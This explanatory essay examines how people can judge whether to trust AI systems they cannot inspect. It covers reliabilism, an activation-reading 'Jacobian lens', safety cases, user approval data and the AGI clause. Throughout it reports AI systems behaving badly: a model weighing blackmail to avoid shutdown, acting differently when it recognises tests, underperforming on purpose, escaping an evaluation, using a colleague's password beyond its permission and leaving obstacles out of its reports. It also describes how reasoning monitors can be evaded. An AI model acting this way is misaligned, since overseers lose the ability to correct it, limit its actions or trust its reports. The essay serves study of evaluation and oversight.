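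For an automatic insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar almost never falls below a dangerous threshold. The verifier would have to prove this for every meal and dose the model allows, including combinations no one has tested. Such a proof could support a much stronger claim than any practical number of trials.

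The main objection is that someone has to model the world first. One bad definition can make a Lean proof mean something other than what its author intended, and here the definitions have to describe patients, machines and other people instead of numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to include uncertainty, so the guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty. This helps with things the modellers know they cannot predict, such as the size of the next meal, but less with things they have not thought of.

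The objection is weakest for narrow systems in surroundings that engineers understand. A model of those surroundings may need only a few equations, and sensors can switch the system off when their readings no longer fit the model. The objection is strongest for a general-purpose agent with internet access, whose world model would have to include the people and software it might encounter. Even the insulin pump could satisfy its proof and still give too much insulin to a patient who goes for a run, if its equations leave out exercise.

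## Judging a system whose workings cannot be read

When nobody can check every output of a large model or prove the whole system safe, people who want to rely on it have to judge it by its record and by what they can learn about its workings. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. To produce an answer, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and does arithmetic on them. The intermediate results are called activations. OpenAI can print out any weight or activation in Astra, but, as with the navigation app's traffic predictions, none of these numbers is a reason for the model's answer.

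### Hidden from whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) divides this into two problems. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time.

Astra's customers lack access to the system's workings, and OpenAI's engineers have access but cannot survey all the steps. A model with 100 billion weights does very roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so someone who checked one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years for a single token. Even then, the check would show only that the arithmetic was correct, which does not establish that the model's answer was right.

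Writing about updates, Ferrario and Hatherley describe more ordinary obstacles. There may be no information about a change because nobody kept a log. The information may be in a document that a doctor has no time to find during an emergency, or it may be too technical for her to use. Better record-keeping can remove these obstacles without making the arithmetic any easier to interpret.

### Justifying belief by a record

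Durán and Formanek wrote about scientific simulations, which also run through too many steps for anyone to check. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A drinker who doesn't know how the machine works can still expect a reliable one that makes a good cup today to make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck.

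Goldman does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons, and those reasons need support of their own. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. They name four sources of support:

- verification and validation: checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis: building several different models and seeing whether they agree
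- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán has since extended the position from simulations to more kinds of algorithms. The four sources provide less support for a language model than for a simulation. Verification compares a program with equations written beforehand, and nobody has equations for good legal advice. Robustness analysis works best with models that differ, but companies train their language models on much of the same text, so several models may share a mistake. One version's history of success may not apply to the next version. Most of the support therefore has to come from validation, which for a language model means testing it and marking the answers.

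Medicine is the best precedent for relying on something that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also relied on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A hospital may harm patients if it chooses a diagnostic system it can interpret over a more accurate one that it cannot.

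### Where the record runs out

According to the reliabilist argument, a system's record justifies trusting it only in similar situations. Critics object that people cannot tell which situations are similar for a system whose workings they cannot read. For example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, and the hospital records supported this. The records did not show that hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the same ratings to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

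One reply is that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that hospitals should use a system only for decisions it has been tested on. This is good advice for a system that answers one question, but it is hard to follow with a general-purpose model, because users bring it new decisions every day. Knowing how a system works is therefore useful mainly for judging whether its past results apply to a new decision. Once the researchers saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk, they recognised the danger and chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

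A good record can also hide a rare but serious error, as when a face-recognition system that is nearly always right leads to the arrest of an innocent person. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* starts from computational reliabilism and argues that those with a stake in a system, including the public, cannot simply assume its results are correct when errors could have serious moral or legal consequences. Members of the public can rarely test such a system themselves, so they need someone else to do it.

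### Whether brains are opaque in the same way

Chen and colleagues judge models as we judge other people, by their behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, calls this symmetry "fictitious". Scientists do not fully understand what produces human thought, and the concept of intelligence comes from people. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens from statistics. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to credit them with understanding. To establish AGI, he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

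No machine could meet that requirement, because a program's code and weights always account for what it does. The operating principle also explains less than he suggests, just as evolution explains why people have brains but not why a doctor chose one diagnosis over another. Training a model to predict tokens might teach it to copy familiar phrases or to work out the answer, and we can't tell which happened from the principle alone.

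People are also unreliable when they explain their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", they defend choices that they did not make. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a finding about a language model, whose explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. In both cases, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of the real cause.

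Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but researchers have much better access to models than to brains. They can copy a model, run it repeatedly from the same starting point and change one internal quantity at a time. The advantage with people, as with learner drivers, is that there is a long record of others like them.

### One test at four levels of access

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what different levels of access can reveal. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave the model a fictional job as an assistant with access to a company's email. It found that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each to see whether the model would blackmail the executive.

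Someone who saw only the outputs would find no attempt at blackmail in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, this would support the claim that the model attempts blackmail less than 1.7% of the time in such situations.

The record is less impressive once we read the model's written reasoning. In 71% of the runs, the model wrote that the scenario was a test. Excluding these leaves about 52 runs, enough to support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5.6%. The model may have recognised the test in those runs too, without saying so in writing.

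A tester with access to the activations can look for this silent recognition. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activations at one layer of the model, ℓ, for the token at position *t*. These form a long list of numbers, h.
2. Calculate how a small change in h would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
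3. Average the Jacobians over 1,000 ordinary texts. This removes effects specific to any one text and leaves the activations' general tendency to make the model produce certain words.
4. Use the average to convert new activations into a ranked list of words.

In symbols, the average is

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

and the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

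Here W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into a score for each token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

While the model read about the affair, the lens produced words such as "leverage" and "scandal". When the model reached the news of the shutdown, the words included "threat" and "survival". The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the scenario, before the model had written anything.

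Finding these words does not prove that they affect what the model does, so the researchers removed the parts of the activations associated with 28 test-related tokens. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. Recognising the test was therefore only one cause of its good behaviour.

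The fourth level is access to training records. Gurnee and colleagues examined four saved versions of a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat at programming. The first was saved before the harmful training, the second after the model had studied documents describing ways to cheat, the third after practice on coding tasks, and the fourth after safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens produced almost no words related to deception for the first version, many for the second, more for the third and somewhat fewer for the fourth.

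The safety training had made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as a coding agent. An auditor who saw only its chats might approve it. With the training records, she could see when the problem began and would know to test it on coding tasks. She could also check whether the model had seen the test questions before.

### What the lens can miss

The evidence is strong that the lens detects something the model uses. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for "Spanish" with those for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish text. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But it kept writing in Spanish, so its automatic choice of the next word did not depend on the replaced activations.

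This is also the method's main weakness. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out well-practised bad behaviour without using the activations that the lens reads, which account for less than a tenth of the variation at any layer. So an auditor who finds no suspicious words cannot rule out bad behaviour.

The words the lens shows can be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared when the model in the blackmail test recognised that the scenario was invented, and when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had given it false search results. But it also appeared when Opus 4.6 was planning a deception itself. After failing to find a fault in some software, the model decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. Because the lens mostly shows single tokens and not how they relate, the auditor has to work out the meaning from the context.

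Researchers also have to know which words to look for. In this study, they chose the 28 test-related tokens from words that appeared in the same six scenarios, and they already knew what they had trained the cheating model to do. An auditor investigating an unknown problem would not have this help. The study comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that people can inspect its models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

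Developers can also change what an auditor sees. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent in its activations even when nobody asked for a reflection. On one test, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed those words from its activations. The words accompanied a real improvement here, but an auditor should still find out whether the developer trained the model to produce the signs she is looking for.

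### Astra's written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to examine than activations, and anyone who can read can check it for warning signs. It is useful evidence only if it reflects what determined the answer. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that people can test from stories that make a result seem reasonable afterwards. One way to test an explanation is to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

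On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's written reasoning had become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning, and notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

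OpenAI bases its warning largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so the results do not show that Astra does this without being told. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Across its alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on written reasoning.

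This affects how much weight to give one of Astra's better results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of that difference could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to notice. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. A test that records a model's actions, such as deleting data without permission, is less open to this doubt.

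Outside experts also worried about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a looped Transformer, a kind of network that passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard to prevent this. The experts did not necessarily think that the design made Astra itself harder to monitor.

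### When a model recognises a test

Test-awareness is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. It weakens evidence from behaviour because a model that acts differently under test builds up a record that may not apply to normal use. Suppose that a model fails at rate *a* when it takes a situation for a test and at rate *b* when it takes it for real. If it takes a share *r* of situations for tests, its overall failure rate is

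ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose a model never fails when it believes it is being tested, and fails 7% of the time when it believes the situation is real. The 7% is the rate of blackmail after the researchers' intervention. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the tester will measure a failure rate of 0.7%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its failure rate in use will be about 6.7%, almost ten times as high. Running more trials would make the 0.7% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 6.7%.

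These figures illustrate the problem but do not predict how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail anyone, because the scenario was extreme and removing test-related activations is not the same as giving the model a real job. A model's recognition of a test doesn't prove that its good behaviour is insincere, since most of the refusals remained after those activations were removed.

A model could also perform worse in tests than in normal use. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when told to, without the monitors detecting it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks them. Testers can reduce the problem by using recordings of real work, which are harder for a model to distinguish from normal use than invented scenarios are.

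### A small safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose that a company wants an agent built on Astra to pay invoices from 20 regular suppliers without a person's approval. It receives about 50 invoices a day, averaging £80. The company might argue as follows:

| Step | Evidence | What could undermine it |
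|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent makes fewer than one wrong payment per 1,000 past invoices | 2,995 varied invoices without a wrong payment | The person marking the results missed some errors |
| 2. New invoices will resemble the old ones | Software sends unfamiliar suppliers and formats to a clerk | A supplier starts charging in a new way |
| 3. The agent will treat live invoices as it treated the test | Its written reasoning shows no sign that it recognised a test | The agent recognised the test without writing so |
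| 4. The agent will not change | A contract fixes the version, and the company repeats the test before any update | The provider makes an unannounced change |
| 5. If an earlier step fails, the loss will be limited | Separate software pays only known accounts, up to £500 per invoice and £5,000 a day, and a clerk checks the accounts every week | The payment software has a fault, or the clerk misses an error |

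The company needs the first four steps to claim that wrong payments will be rare. Step 3 is the weakest of these, because Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's and the company has no access to the activations. The company has to rely on OpenAI's checks unless a contract or a law gives an outside auditor access. Even that auditor would have only partial methods, such as the Jacobian lens.

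Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of steps 1, 2 and 4 but only 60% sure of step 3. If the steps are independent, it can be about 51% sure of all four. Increasing its confidence in each of the other three steps to 99% would raise that to only 58%, whereas increasing its confidence in step 3 to 90% would raise it to 77%. The company should therefore work on step 3 before it tests more old invoices.

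A company could test an agent that pays invoices without reading the model's workings. For 60 working days, the agent could process live invoices while a clerk makes the actual payments and the software records what the agent would have paid. If the agent receives exactly the same messages before and after it takes over, it has no way to tell that it is in a trial. The company would then have about 3,000 results from live invoices.

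Step 5 protects the company in a different way, because the limits work however the agent behaves. With a daily limit of £5,000 and a weekly check, the agent could wrongly pay out at most £25,000 before the clerk could notice. Without the daily limit, 50 payments a day of £500 each would total £125,000 over the week.

The live trial still leaves a gap in step 3, because 60 ordinary days may not include the rare event that changes how the agent behaves, such as an email saying that the company is about to replace it. If such an email arrives later, the company will have to depend on the limits in step 5.

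## Comparing people's trust with the system's record

Most people who rely on an AI system go by experience, habit or how convincing its answers sound, rather than writing a safety case. Their trust may therefore not match how often the system is right. Researchers can ask people whether they trust a system, or watch what people let it do without checking, but neither method takes the system's record into account. To measure how well trust matches that record, researchers have to compare the answers people accept with the answers that turn out to be correct.

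### Different users of one system

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A hurried user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, while a careful user accepts 76 right and 4 wrong. The table adds three other ways of using the same answers:

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Answers left to redo |
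|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Hurried | 76 | 16 | 83% | 8 |
| Careful | 76 | 4 | 95% | 20 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| Sceptical | 40 | 1 | 98% | 59 |

The hurried user gains little from checking, because she rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. The random user's level of trust matches the system's accuracy, yet he does no better than someone who accepts everything. A survey could therefore find that people trust a system to the right degree on average, even though they cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. The sceptic makes very few mistakes but has to redo 40 answers that were already right.

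A short formula gives the value of a person's acceptance as evidence:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before anyone looked × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The odds that an answer is right start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The careful user accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance raises the odds to 19 to 1. The hurried user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance raises the odds only to 4.75 to 1. If someone accepts right and wrong answers equally often, their acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

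### What people say

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the answers of 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Respondents could raise several concerns and raised 2.3 on average.

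The interviewer had asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Because that question is about the future, someone who double-checks every AI answer today might have talked about jobs instead of unreliability. A count across the whole interview is more informative. It found that 37% of people said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen. Only 22% described AI as a help with decisions.

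The lawyers' answers show why such figures are hard to interpret. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability, yet they also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. A lawyer who once caught an invented citation may now check every citation and still find the rest of the work useful. Her trust would then match the system's reliability, but nobody compared what the lawyers accepted with what was correct.

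Some respondents described why it is hard to match trust to a system's record. An American said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". A researcher had received answers that were consistent with each other, confident, and "wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Anthropic selected these quotations, so they don't show how common the experience is. But they illustrate what low discrimination, as in Princeton's reliability tests, means for users, who get no sign of which answers to check.

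All the respondents were active users who had found some value in AI, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. The general public may be warier, but a survey has to specify what people are trusting. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. That question was about companies, and someone can distrust OpenAI's management while trusting Astra to add up a column of figures.

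Programmers can use AI tools often without putting much trust in any single output. Pranav V and colleagues cite a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of AI tools accepted few of the tools' suggestions at first.

### What people let agents do

In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

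Growing trust is the most obvious of several possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and only later changed the default. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust had grown.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they stop approving every step and instead watch for when they need to step in. This is plausible, though an interruption doesn't always mean someone has caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, people were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

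The pattern is less reassuring among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people don't supervise complex work less because the agents have a better record on it. METR's results suggest that the record is worse, since agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. However, some of these customers may review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

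Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even very long uninterrupted turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. An even chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone. Better support comes from Anthropic's own staff, who relied on the agent more as its results improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

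### Whether approval means that someone has checked

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate could be sensible. To find out, someone has to slip in a request that users should refuse and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

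Anthropic used this study to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people do badly. The testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and no real project depended on it. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check the requests more carefully. Low stakes cannot explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning. However, the people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

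We can roughly estimate how much such approval reduces the share of dangerous commands by assuming that the testers approved safe commands at the ordinary rate of 97%. They approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones, so the ratio in the formula is about 1.12. If 10 in every 1,000 requested commands were dangerous, about 9 in every 1,000 approved commands would be dangerous.

A run of 2,995 independent successes would support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but a company could not support that claim with 2,995 approvals from its log. Suppose that about 30 of the requests in the log, or 1%, were dangerous. If people refused requests at the same rates as the testers, they would have refused four of these and roughly 90 safe ones. The log would not show which refusals were correct, and the 26 dangerous requests that people approved would look like successes.

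People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Before starting a larger job, Claude Code may present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans. A rejected plan is not necessarily bad, since the user may prefer another approach. But users reject only 3% of single commands, which suggests that their willingness to approve depends on what they have to decide and how often, as well as on their opinion of the system.

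### Putting trust in the checks around the model

Some organisations try to rely as little as possible on anyone's opinion of the model. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. One described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. Another, a consultant on underwater vehicles, had a customer who wanted autonomous operation at the press of a button. The project team would have to divide that vision into 250 testable parts.

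A third works on driver-assistance systems and aims for about one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, so a developer's good experience with a model is nowhere near enough evidence for it. Most of the evidence has to come from the engineering around the model. Bosch and colleagues mention designs that treat the model as untrusted and build the safeguards into the surrounding software, much as the invoice company's payment limits work however its agent behaves.

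The researchers propose that organisations get into trouble when the authority they give an AI system doesn't match their means of supporting it. Too much authority creates danger, and too little creates needless work. This is still a hypothesis, drawn from a small sample that they chose for variety, partly through their own contacts. They illustrate the danger with a national ministry where 94% of staff use generative AI every day while officials are still writing the policies on its use. That figure shows how widely staff rely on these systems, but it isn't evidence that they have good grounds to do so.

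The evidence someone needs also depends on who will review the work. Pranav V and colleagues give the example of a patch, a small repair to a program. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, she mainly needs to know that it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent adds the same patch without review, people also need to consider how much damage a subtle fault could do, how soon anyone would notice it, and whether the agent will be as dependable next time.

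### Why OpenAI held back a more capable model

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in the model's judgement. It supported this with a new test, designed after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

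That result did not hold in every test of whether the system stayed within bounds. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's standard safeguards turned off, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release in late September. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a task, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its actions to users. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model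 was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue without asking for permission and use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

An ordinary benchmark could reward the behaviour that worried OpenAI. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a meeting room, and the booking system refuses because she doesn't have permission. One agent stops and tells her. Another finds a colleague's password in a shared file, books the room and reports only that the booking is complete. A test that checks only whether the room is booked would fail the first agent and pass the second.

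The incomplete report does further harm because many users judge an agent's work by the agent's own account of it. If the report leaves out the password, the woman has no reason to reject the booking. Even if she reads the report carefully, her trust can match the agent's conduct only as closely as the report does.

OpenAI's decision is more credible than a favourable announcement would be, because the company gave up a new product shortly before its developer conference. But it was also under scrutiny for several recent incidents, and a cautious decision may have helped its reputation. Jain's statement included no figures, so outsiders cannot work out from it how far the model fell short. She also said that the bar is especially high for models OpenAI ships to users, so failing to meet it does not rule out every use inside the company.

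OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction does not depend on those systems behaving well.

GPT-6.2 did not clearly solve the reporting problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two stated reasons for holding it back, yet OpenAI released a model that did worse on this measure than the one customers already had. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6.

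OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. The blogger argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline.

Developers can influence when the model stops to ask. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, ask when the scope of a task changes substantially, and check with the user before doing anything destructive. If people examine a plan more closely than a routine command, asking them less often about more important matters may make their approval more meaningful. That depends on the model recognising which matters are important and reporting them fully.

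### When trust is evidence of reliability

Trust is good evidence that a system is reliable only if the people who trust it would have found out when it was wrong. A baker who uses a system to forecast bread sales can count the unsold loaves every evening. If she still relies on the forecasts after a year, her trust reflects some 300 comparisons between forecast and result. A tenant who uses a system to interpret his lease may not discover a mistake until he tries to move out. He might report as much trust as the baker in a survey and be equally willing to act on the output, but his trust is almost no evidence that the system is reliable, even if a million tenants in his position share it.

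Distrust needs the same scrutiny as trust. If the baker stops using the system after a month of bad forecasts, other bakers have a reason to be careful, but her refusal to try it because she dislikes the company that makes it would not be evidence about its accuracy. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 is also a reason to be careful, because it followed tests of what the model did.

Heavy use is better evidence that a system is useful than that it is reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which few would do if it didn't help them. But a programmer can benefit from an agent that often fails if she notices the failures and can fix them easily. Anyone who cites those 20 hours, or the 40% of sessions without approval, as a sign that AI can work unsupervised still has to show how the unsupervised work turned out.

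## Setting the standard and choosing the judge

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for a claim of AGI is good enough. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to leave that decision to a panel of experts, and the forecasting site Metaculus has written rules for deciding. Governments and auditors also examine AI systems, but mostly to find out whether they are dangerous.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned

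Under the October agreement, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) both published, an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the verdict. The companies amended the agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced identical terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
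| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Programmers' access to OpenAI's models | Through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with a few exceptions | Through any cloud provider |

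The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that the April agreement replaced the AGI trigger with two dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence (*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, 2026). The companies' announcements confirm this for the payments, which now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". But the 2032 date was already in the October agreement, and the April agreement only made the licence non-exclusive. Neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel. Two months earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) infers from the new wording that the clause is dead. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement supports this inference.

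An outside panel made sense while the clause lasted. OpenAI would have gained from a verdict that AGI had arrived, because its payments would have stopped, and Microsoft would have gained from the opposite verdict. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. OpenAI's leaders might not have agreed on when to make a declaration. Huxiu reported that within about ten days around Astra's launch, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

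The panel also had no public standard to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. According to a news report that Willison quotes, an earlier agreement counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can measure profit, but a company could earn that much from a narrow product with millions of customers. The agreement also required only the ability to earn the profits, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

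### Metaculus's written rules

Metaculus asks people to predict when events will happen, so the author of each question has to state in advance what would count. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets four tests for a single system. A second question, whose rules Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, sets four harder ones:

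| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
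| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Learning or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot |

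These rules give thresholds, which neither Brockman nor Huang did. The first question also limits memorisation by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Both questions require a "unified" system, so a developer cannot pass by bundling four specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe its progress in the game.

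The rules are much weaker on evidence. For both questions, a "confident credible statement" from the developer can replace a demonstration. If there is a dispute over the first question, its author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote. A committee formed the same way can settle the second question without waiting for a demonstration or a statement. The author must choose in good faith, but neither the developer nor its critics have any say.

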